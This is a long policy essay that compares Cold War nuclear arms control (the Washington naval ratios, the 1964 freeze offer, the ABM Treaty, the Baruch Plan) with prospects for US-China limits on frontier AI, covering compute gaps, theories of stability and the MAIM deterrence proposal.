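The more useful difference between 1922 and 1964 is what the weaker side expected to happen without a deal. A fixed ratio of three to five looked good to Japan because it expected to fall further behind, whereas the Soviet Union expected to catch up and so had little reason to want a freeze. This helps McGuire's argument, since tighter export controls are meant to put China in Japan's position. But his strategy requires Beijing to believe that the gap will keep growing for as long as it refuses to sign. Beijing would probably also want some compensation, as Japan did.

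### How far behind China is

Estimates from McGuire, Epoch AI and CAISI put China about six to eight months behind the United States overall. Such estimates measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. By this measure, the Soviet Union was two years behind in land-based missiles at the end of 1964, when it had 180, a number the United States had passed in 1962. But it took the Soviet Union four years, until 1968, to reach the 907 that the United States had in 1964. Similarly, an eight-month gap does not mean China will match today's American models in eight months.

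It is also not obvious how much an eight-month lead matters. McGuire thinks that the capability of the best models, which he describes as the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, doubles every four months. If so, an eight-month lead is a fourfold difference in capability, and the 24-month lead he hopes for would be a 64-fold difference.

Comparisons of computing power make China look much weaker. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, puts the US share of AI compute at 70% and China's at 10%, a ratio of seven to one. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, a ratio of 50 to one. Kahl's figures count the compute each country has, while McGuire's counts the chips each country's companies make in a year.

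An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose American companies make chips with 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies make chips with 2. Of the American units, 70 go to data centres in the United States, 22 go to other countries, and 8 reach China through legal sales, smuggling or rental. China can then use 10 of the 102 units, or about 10%, although its companies made only 2. The United States can use 70, or about 69%.

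It is harder to explain why a country with a seventh of the compute is only months behind. If the compute used in frontier training grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a sevenfold shortage implies a lag of about 17 months, and a 50-fold shortage implies 34. The observed lag is roughly half of the 17 months. Chinese developers can save compute by training on the outputs of American models, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Unreleased American models may also account for some of the difference.

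By compute, China is about where the Soviet Union was in 1964, when it had one launcher for every five American ones. Its best public models are closer to American ones than that. Which comparison matters depends on whether AI, like warheads, reaches a point where having more stops being useful. The American three-to-one lead in warheads changed little in 1972, because the Soviet Union's 2,600 were more than enough to destroy the United States. If a model that is eight months old is good enough to defend a country's networks and run its economy, China may already have rough parity. But if the leader can use its models to speed up its own research, even a four-month gap might be decisive. Nobody knows yet which is true, and the two governments may well guess differently.

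### Three ways to limit an eight-month gap

The form of a limit matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States and each country advances one step a month when unrestrained. China starts at step 0 and the United States at step 8.

| Arrangement | US after 16 months | China after 16 months | Time for China to reach today's US level |
|---|---|---|---|
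| No limit | 24 | 16 | 8 months |
| Freeze at current levels | 8 | 0 | Never |
| Common ceiling at today's US level | 8 | 8 | 8 months |
| Both at half speed | 16 | 8 | 16 months |

Like Johnson's 1964 offer, the freeze would preserve an American lead, and Salib expects Beijing to refuse anything like it. The common ceiling would end that lead, which is a drawback for Washington. If both countries developed AI at half speed, China would be worse off than in a race if it cares about when it reaches a given level, but no worse off if it cares only about how many steps behind the United States it is.

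A compromise would put the ceiling somewhat above the current American level. If the ceiling were step 14, the United States would reach it in six months and China in 14 months. The Americans would keep their lead for a while, and China would know when it would end. Ford and Brezhnev did roughly this with multiple-warhead missiles. They agreed on a limit of 1,320, which was higher than either side's force, and the Soviet Union started near zero.

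A common ceiling on compute would offer China less the longer China took to reach it. In the invented numbers above, suppose each country may have up to 70 units and China starts with 10. If China can add only the 2 units a year that its own companies make, it needs 30 years to reach the ceiling. If Chinese production doubles every year, it needs five years. If production stays flat but China keeps getting 8 units a year from American companies, it needs six. An equal limit would therefore mean little to Beijing as long as export controls stayed in place, which makes it difficult to follow McGuire's advice and keep the controls out of the talks.

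### China's refusal to discuss its nuclear forces

China's position on its own nuclear weapons looks like the Soviet position of 1964. In 2025 outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. Chinese diplomats say the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to join talks if the United States came down to the Chinese level, though he did not expect that to happen. American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

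China has been willing to sign at least one arms control treaty that would leave it behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and had far more data for designing warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which weakens the commitment. China also belongs to more than a dozen multilateral arms control and non-proliferation agreements, and it has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia. The agreements it avoids are mainly bilateral ones that would cap its weapons.

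Inferiority is only one possible reason for China's refusal to negotiate limits. A small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy does not know where all of it is, so inspections would be more dangerous to China than to the United States. The Soviet refusal in 1964 is ambiguous in the same way. If China built up to 1,500 warheads and agreed to talks in the 2030s, that would not show which reason had mattered, because a larger force would both bring China closer to parity and give it less to fear from inspections.

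### What would settle the question

Soviet records of how the leadership discussed the freeze in 1964 would help test the case for parity. That case would lose its best example if the generals turned out to have cared mostly about hiding their missiles, but it would be much stronger if the records showed that the leadership would have refused even a freeze without inspectors.

The American government could learn more about whether AI limits require rough parity by making China different offers than by studying the Cold War. It could propose a freeze on the size of training runs, then a common ceiling that China could reach, with the same inspections under both proposals. If Beijing rejected the freeze but bargained seriously over the ceiling, it would probably want parity. If it rejected both and became interested only when the inspections got lighter, secrecy would be the larger obstacle.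 If it rejected even a reachable ceiling with light inspections, it might hope to overtake the United States, or it might not trust Washington to keep the agreement. But Washington would have to be willing to offer equality while it was ahead, which it was not willing to do in 1964.

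## Whether rivals must first agree on what stability means

Some scholars think rivals must agree on what makes a military balance safe before they can negotiate limits. In the 1960s American officials asked the Soviet Union to give up missile defences, on the theory that these purely defensive weapons make nuclear war more likely. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told the British in February 1967 that this was "obscurantism and misanthropy". Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. If Moscow signed because it had come to accept the American theory, then Washington and Beijing may need a common theory of what makes AI dangerous before they can limit it. If Moscow had other reasons, they may be able to agree on limits without one.

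### Why secure weapons calm a crisis

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the classic version of the American theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that weapons affect the chance of such a war largely by changing the incentive to strike first. Cutting arsenals does not always reduce that incentive, since a small force can be easier to destroy.

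Suppose two countries are in a crisis, and each suspects that the other is about to attack. A country loses 100 points if the enemy attacks first. It loses only 60 if it attacks first itself, because it destroys some of the weapons that would have hit it. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting costs 100*p* on average, so attacking first makes sense once *p* is above 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show what different weapons do to the decision:

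| | Loss from attacking first | Loss if the enemy attacks first | Attacking first pays if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy's weapons are vulnerable | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Enemy has a second-strike force | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Enemy's weapons are vulnerable and the attacker has an ABM system | 20 | 95 | 21% |

The enemy can make the same calculation. If it knows that you are tempted to attack, it has more reason to attack you, which gives you more reason to act sooner. Second-strike forces on both sides stop this cycle, because neither side gains much by striking first. On this theory, each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack.

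The last row shows why a defence can be dangerous. Interceptors that could do little against a full attack may be able to stop the few warheads a rival has left after a first strike, so an ABM system is most useful to a country that strikes first.

### How a defence prompts more missiles

The other side can respond to an ABM system by building more weapons. The number it needs is

(warheads that must arrive + warheads the defence stops) ÷ share of the force that survives a first strike

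Suppose the Soviet Union wants 100 warheads to reach the United States after an American strike that destroys 90% of its force. Without an American defence, it needs 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 warheads. The United States then builds 200 interceptors and plans to fire two at each incoming warhead, so they stop 100. The Soviet Union now needs 200 surviving warheads, or 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 in total. A cautious Soviet planner who fears that every interceptor will hit a different warhead asks for 3,000. The Soviet Union has thus responded to 200 interceptors with 1,000 to 2,000 extra warheads, and American planners have to worry about their use in a first strike.

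The reaction is smaller if the Soviet force is harder to destroy. If half of it would survive, say in submarines, the Soviet Union needs 200 warheads without an American defence and 400 to 600 with one.

Robert McNamara used this argument against the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted an ABM system called Nike-X because it would save some lives. According to the U.S. State Department, McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would add just enough weapons to overwhelm it, and the United States would have spent billions for no real gain. He thought deterrence rested on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said that 400 American warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population, and that U.S. forces on alert carried more than 2,200.

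The United States reacted much as the example predicts. When it saw the Soviet Union building an ABM system around Moscow, it assumed the system would spread across the country. In *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara later called this assumption reasonable but perhaps incorrect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records a meeting in Moscow that December, where George Rathjens, an American arms control specialist, told Soviet scientists that multiple warheads were the American response to ABM, and perhaps an overreaction. He added that Americans could not tell whether another Soviet system, the Tallinn line, was for use against bombers or missiles, and would probably react as if it were for both. The Tallinn line turned out to be an air defence system.

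### Kosygin's objections

In 1964, American scientists argued against ABM systems in discussions with Soviet colleagues, partly through the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans said the systems would not stop a determined adversary and would set off a race between offence and defence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later recalled that the Soviet side had not thought the proposal worth analysing. He said they remembered the destruction of the Second World War and could not have put the proposal to their public, or even to themselves.

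Kosygin's reaction in London in February 1967 was more sophisticated than the insult suggests. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) reports that he told Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, that he fully understood how one side's defences would stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons. He objected to the American argument that offensive weapons were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also argued that if both sides scrapped their ABM plans, they would spend the money on offensive weapons.

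He met McNamara that June at Glassboro, New Jersey, where the United States first argued to Soviet leaders that missile defences should be limited, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). Over lunch, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans were willing to consider the whole arms race, and McNamara said that was what he was suggesting. Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* shows that they still set no date for talks. Kosygin said he was still shocked by McNamara's remark about cheap offensive weapons, and that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

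Kosygin accepted the mechanism in the American theory, so ignorance of it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle at Glassboro. People often remember the meeting as a clash between two ways of thinking, and a photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that the large audience had inhibited Kosygin and that McNamara should have briefed him in private. Dobrynin also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments no diplomat could answer, as Thompson reported in a 1967 letter in the National Security Archive. Moscow was also building missiles quickly that year and had reason to wait.

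### What the scientists agreed on in Moscow

In December 1967 seven Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met the Soviet Pugwash group in Moscow, hoping to change the Soviets' views. The American chairman, the biochemist Paul Doty, said that stable deterrence required both sides to have a secure second strike and neither to have a first-strike capability. The Soviet scientists welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offence and defence together. They thought the Americans had changed their views, which pleased Millionshchikov.

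Not everyone accepted the theory. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet rocket specialist, thought that both sides would keep improving the range and accuracy of their missiles whatever happened in defence, though he conceded that an ABM system could affect the numbers. Doty asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop adding missiles if the United States stayed at about 2,200 missiles and bombers. Millionshchikov replied that reductions depended mainly on confidence, and that the Vietnam War had damaged it. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, said that trust was important but that they also had to ask how an agreement would work without it.

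The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why Americans praised missile submarines as a safe second-strike force but worried about Soviet missiles on mobile launchers. Rathjens replied that submarines were large and could be counted during construction, while mobile missiles were harder to see. Kapitsa's question exposed a problem in the theory, because hiding weapons strengthens deterrence but makes limits harder to verify. AI data centres pose the same problem, since spreading them out would protect them from attack but make a limit on compute harder to check.

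### The logic of the ABM Treaty

The 1972 treaty banned any defence of the whole country. It allowed each side two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, adds that the treaty banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

These terms fit the theory fairly well. A site that protects missiles strengthens its owner's second-strike force, and one that protects the capital might give leaders more time to decide how to respond. Neither does much to protect the owner's cities from retaliation, so the other side's deterrent still works. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defences would also reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

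Events supported Kosygin's practical objection more than Kissinger's assurance. Between 1972 and 1979 the American stock of strategic warheads grew by more than a third, and the Soviet stock more than doubled. The totals might have been even higher without the treaty, but both countries still had other reasons to build warheads after the defences were removed.

### How much the experts changed Soviet policy

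The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives American experts much of the credit for the treaty. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he calls them an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share a policy goal and beliefs about cause and effect. They developed the theory of arms control at home, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He concludes that transnational contacts were at times crucial because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

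The scientists could plausibly have influenced the Soviet government. Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade it to accept limits on ABM systems, according to Physics Today. Alexander Shchukin, who questioned the Americans closely in December 1967, later joined the Soviet delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

Some of the testimony comes from people with a reason to stress the influence of scientists. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements in a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reproduced in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a group of Soviet scientists writing to American scientists in the 1980s, after Reagan had announced SDI. They recalled that American physicists had convinced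 the group's seniors that missile defence was futile and counterproductive, an argument that both the Soviet and American scientists wanted to revive.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), weighs Evangelista's case and finds it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits without believing that ABM systems were destabilising. In this account, respected scientists gave the leaders another reason for a policy they already had reasons to favour.

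Another consideration was the weapon's poor performance. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had scaled back its own ABM system, probably because Soviet leaders recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it. A leader who thinks a defence is useless can sign a ban as readily as one who thinks it is dangerous. Because neither country had a working defence, there was no way to tell which belief mattered.

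### Pipes, Garthoff and the Soviet doctrine

Americans argued in the late 1970s about whether the Soviet Union had ever accepted the theory. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, wrote in *Commentary* in 1977 that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. He relied mainly on Soviet military writings, which called for larger forces, strong defences for the population, and pre-emptive attacks on the enemy's weapons. He thought a country that had lost 20 million people in the Second World War judged losses differently from the United States. If Pipes was right, the United States had signed a treaty about stability with a government that did not accept the theory.

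Raymond Garthoff, a former executive secretary of the American delegation at the arms talks, took the opposite view in *International Security* in 1978. He drew on a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff and on Soviet statements in the negotiations. When the talks opened in 1969, the Soviet delegation had said that a country attacked first could still strike back with destructive force, so starting a nuclear war would be suicide. Garthoff concluded that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence as a fact, even though their officers still planned for war.

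Pipes and Garthoff were partly describing different people. A general has to plan for the failure of deterrence and naturally wants an advantage if it fails. A political leader can read the same plans and be horrified. Andrian Danilevich, a former Soviet general, told American interviewers in the early 1990s about a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely only an exercise. Danilevich's story fits Garthoff's account of the leadership but doesn't refute what Pipes found in the military writings.

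The same question arises about Washington. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. Burr quotes him suggesting that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. In Schelling and Halperin's theory, the Soviet ability to retaliate made both countries safer, but Kissinger treated it as a reason against the ban.

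Brendan Green and Austin Long found that the United States spent heavily on tracking Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons that were supposed to guarantee a Soviet second strike. They also argue that Soviet leaders noticed and doubted that their forces would survive. Cameron reports that some American officials considered using their new weapons to limit damage in a nuclear war, while others valued them as symbols that reassured allies. Nixon defended the 1972 agreements by appealing to stability while his administration developed a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber.

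### Interests without a common doctrine

Given this record, the two governments probably did not share a doctrine in 1972, but some of their interests overlapped. Nixon wanted to cap the Soviet missile build-up, and Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay for his ABM system. Moscow wanted to stop an American system that was technically ahead of its own. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital, and Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse. Moscow liked the idea, which made it even harder for Nixon to get money from Congress for a larger system.

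Besides having an interest in the treaty, both governments had to believe that neither was about to build a defence that worked. A country about to escape retaliation would have had little reason to ban the defence that made this possible. Later events support this. When Reagan came to think that a shield was possible, his lawyers strained to reinterpret the treaty so that he could test one. George W. Bush, who wanted a defence against smaller nuclear powers, withdrew from it. The two governments therefore didn't need to share a doctrine, as long as both believed that neither could yet protect itself from retaliation.

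Governments that agree only on their interests can still sign a treaty, but without a common doctrine they may limit the wrong things. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued about numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads per target, which affected the incentive to strike first.

### The missing idea of AI stability

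Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND apply a similar argument to AI. As Hatz summarises their 2025 study, the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once they were vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see the benefits of collective restraint.

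The Cold War record suggests that rivals don't need to share a full theory of stability before they negotiate limits, but do need to agree on whether anyone can win. Nobody has yet explained convincingly what stability between AI powers would consist of. A nuclear power can feel safe if its missiles can survive an attack and retaliate, but it isn't clear what a country that is behind in AI would need to keep to feel equally safe.

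The collection by Kreps and colleagues shows that American experts do not agree on the answer either. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the danger lies in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. During that period governments have to guess at each other's progress and intentions, as the superpowers did between 1945 and 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided that each side can see the other's test results and the scale of its training. She suggests that rivals could eventually use AGI to simulate crises and see how the other side might interpret a threat.

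Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competition tempts companies to cut corners. He notes that they now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas they sometimes used to hold models back for months. He also expects advanced AI sooner than Kreps does. Writing in 2025, she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while he expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027.

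Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race discourages. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress could suffer if its rival does not. Her proposal may still usefully describe what a good agreement would provide, but it gives little reason to expect racing alone to provide it. Her disagreement with Brundage also makes it hard to repeat the process Adler describes, in which American experts worked out a theory among themselves and then exported it.

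### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most ambitious attempt to define stability for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

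Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government that sees a rival close to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will expect the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the system. Both outcomes threaten its survival, so it will sabotage the project. It could start by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres or their power supply. Each government knows that the other would do this, so neither tries to dominate. They think the AI powers are already in this position. To make it stable, they want governments to communicate how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what they are doing.

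Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first. This difference seems to be the most serious problem, because a government that waits too long may face a rival it can no longer stop. It therefore has a reason to act early and on weak evidence, which is the incentive Schelling and Halperin wanted to remove.

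A state would also struggle to know when to act, because ordinary commercial progress may look much like a bid for dominance. Sabotage might not work for long, since the victim can restore a saved copy of the model, repair its equipment and spread the next training run over more sites. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

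Supporters can reply that sabotage does not have to be certain to succeed in order to deter. A training run is expensive, and even a moderate risk of losing it may persuade a government to negotiate. MAIM also requires no treaty, which is an advantage while the two sides have no common theory. But it would only work if each side knew roughly what the other would treat as intolerable, which is much of what a common theory would have to provide.

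### When one side expects to win for good

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that an attacker would need either a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys, moving its weapons to randomly chosen places, and keeping its command systems off outside networks.

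A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a desperate government could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them by undersea drone. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea can make an invasion too dangerous to attempt, even though its economy is tiny.

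If he is right, China does not need to match American AI to protect its most important interests, and it has less reason to attack American data centres. But he takes no position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and he accepts that AI could weaken existing second-strike forces and prompt a costly arms race while governments repair them. Countermeasures also take time, which a very rapid advance might not allow.

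Karl Mueller's chapter adds that leaders act on what they believe. A first strike that depends on AI may be a fantasy, but a government that fears one could still attack to prevent it. The following invented numbers show how much depends on belief. Suppose that living under a rival's permanent monopoly would cost a government 100 points, that attacking the rival's AI project would cost 20, and that the attack has a 50% chance of preventing the monopoly. If *q* is the government's estimate that the rival will otherwise get the monopoly, attacking pays when

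0.5 × *q* × 100 > 20, or *q* > 40%

Now suppose the rival's technology stays the same, but Fearon persuades the government that its nuclear weapons would protect it, so that it would lose only 30 points if the rival gained a monopoly. Even if the monopoly were otherwise certain, attacking would save the government just 15 points on average, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking.

The leader's beliefs matter as much. A government that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason of this kind to sign a limit, though it might still want one if it feared losing control of its own systems. It could also misjudge its rival. Suppose American officials think Beijing puts *q* at 10%, when Beijing puts it at 60%. They would see no reason to reassure Chinese leaders, who would see a reason to attack. Mueller lists three ways to prevent such an attack: protect the data centres, threaten to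 retaliate, or make the existing situation more attractive to the other side, for example by sharing technology. Threats are the least reliable against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. A strategy of widening the American lead, like McGuire's, could therefore also require a good deal of reassurance.

### What would show that views were converging

The dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could show whether both sides' officials fear the same things. A joint statement would be weak evidence, because diplomats can agree on words that their governments ignore. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese and American officials could defend the same idea to their own armed forces. Millionshchikov expected similar scrutiny at home in 1967, when he said that a Soviet leader would examine him like a student if he brought back the American questions,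 and that he did not yet have the answers.

Proposals from the other side would be better evidence. Soviet negotiators eventually proposed that the ABM Treaty explicitly ban nationwide defences, and the Americans readily accepted. It would be a similar sign today if China proposed that neither country attack the other's data centres, or that both announce their largest training runs in advance, and gave the danger of a mistaken attack as a reason.

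The strongest evidence would be restraint that meant giving up an advantage. The United States or China could keep AI-enabled cyber operations away from the other's nuclear command systems, or show its rival test results that it would rather keep secret. Washington would have to meet the same standard as Beijing. If it told China that nobody could win the AI race while planning at home for a permanent lead, it would repeat what Nixon did in 1972, and Chinese analysts could recognise this from the American archives.

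## Why limits came after the arsenals were built

When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, their countries already had about 41,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds. A limit on frontier AI would have to come much earlier if it is meant to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems. How realistic that is depends on why the superpowers waited.

| Warheads of all types | United States | Soviet Union | Together |
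|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 304 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | 28,800 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 41,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 | 63,500 |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 28,600 | 47,600 |

The American figures are official counts, but the Soviet figures are outside estimates. Other estimates put the 1986 Soviet peak nearer 45,000. Both sets of figures include short-range weapons, unlike the strategic totals given earlier.

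The combined US and Soviet stockpile grew by more than half in the 14 years after the first limits. MIRVs explain part of this growth, because the Interim Agreement capped launchers but not warheads. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,600 in 1972 to roughly 10,000 in 1986, but this increase was less than a third of the growth in the Soviet stockpile. Most of the rest came from shorter-range and defensive weapons that the 1972 limits did not cover. The first limits therefore came in the middle of the build-up, and the totals fell only after the INF Treaty.

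### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came in the middle of 1946, when the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

Diplomacy had begun well. In December 1945 Moscow surprised the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, by agreeing to a UN commission on atomic energy, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviets insisted only that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

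A board under David Lilienthal, guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then worked out what international control would mean. It proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb material, rather than rely on inspectors to catch cheats. If anyone else ran such a plant, that alone would be a violation, so nobody would have to work out what the plant was for. This was an early answer to the problem of telling civilian and military uses apart.

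Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who kept most of the scheme but added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 14, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left no time for debate, so he wanted no country to be able to veto the penalties.

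Control would come in stages, with the United States sharing more of its knowledge at each one. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system was working. In the meantime, other countries would give up the chance to learn how to make their own.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on nuclear weapons while the United States was still armed, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union had stopped.

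Neither government changed its position in the next six months. On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Soviet officials worried about looking opposed to all control. A scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, complained in October of "passive defense", and in November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given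 it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

The Americans were hardly more flexible. They were bringing their soldiers home from Europe and wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army. Hatz finds that researchers who apply this episode to AI mostly treat it as a warning. Boudreaux, for example, concludes that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

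### The proposal to skip the first hydrogen bomb test

In the spring of 1952, neither country had a hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The United States planned its first full test for that November. That spring the State Department set up a panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American military science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA.

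On May 6 Vannevar Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). An explosion of that size would be very hard to hide, so Washington would learn whether Moscow kept its word without sending inspectors into Soviet territory. Bush stressed that this was an illustration, not a firm proposal.

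A State Department official doubted that the agreement would be useful, even though it needed hardly any verification. American policy held that disclosure and verification had to come before any disarmament, and a deal without inspectors might lead people to think inspectors weren't essential.

The panel also discussed a general "standstill" in armaments. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, thought it was close to impossible because the two sides would have to define categories of weapon and agree on what counted as equal replacements and training. His colleague Robert Tufts said that both countries wanted a preponderance of power rather than a balance. Dulles suggested more modestly that a neutral UN commission could inspect one factory or arms installation in each country, or that each side could invite the other to watch its next atomic test.

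The panel then urged the government not to hold the test, but the test went ahead on November 1. It released 10.4 megatons, about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later and tested a two-stage design like the American one in November 1955.

McGeorge Bundy, who became the panel's secretary and later Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He believed they might have missed a great opportunity. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* partly supports this view, concluding that an earlier committee under Oppenheimer was basically right to oppose the weapon. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of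 weakness. Washington never made the offer, so Bundy could show only that it was worth trying.

### Why the superpowers waited

The most obvious reason limits came after the arsenals were built is that the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. This fits Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan and Khrushchev's rejection of the 1964 freeze. It explains much less about 1952, when the United States was ahead and decided not to offer limits.

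The difficulty of checking compliance is also an incomplete explanation. Satellites help explain why the missile limits came when they did, but the United States rejected limits on large atmospheric tests even though its instruments could detect them from abroad. In 1954 Washington considered a moratorium on such tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* cited a policy that a wider agreement on arms regulation had to come first, and in June the National Security Council decided against the moratorium.

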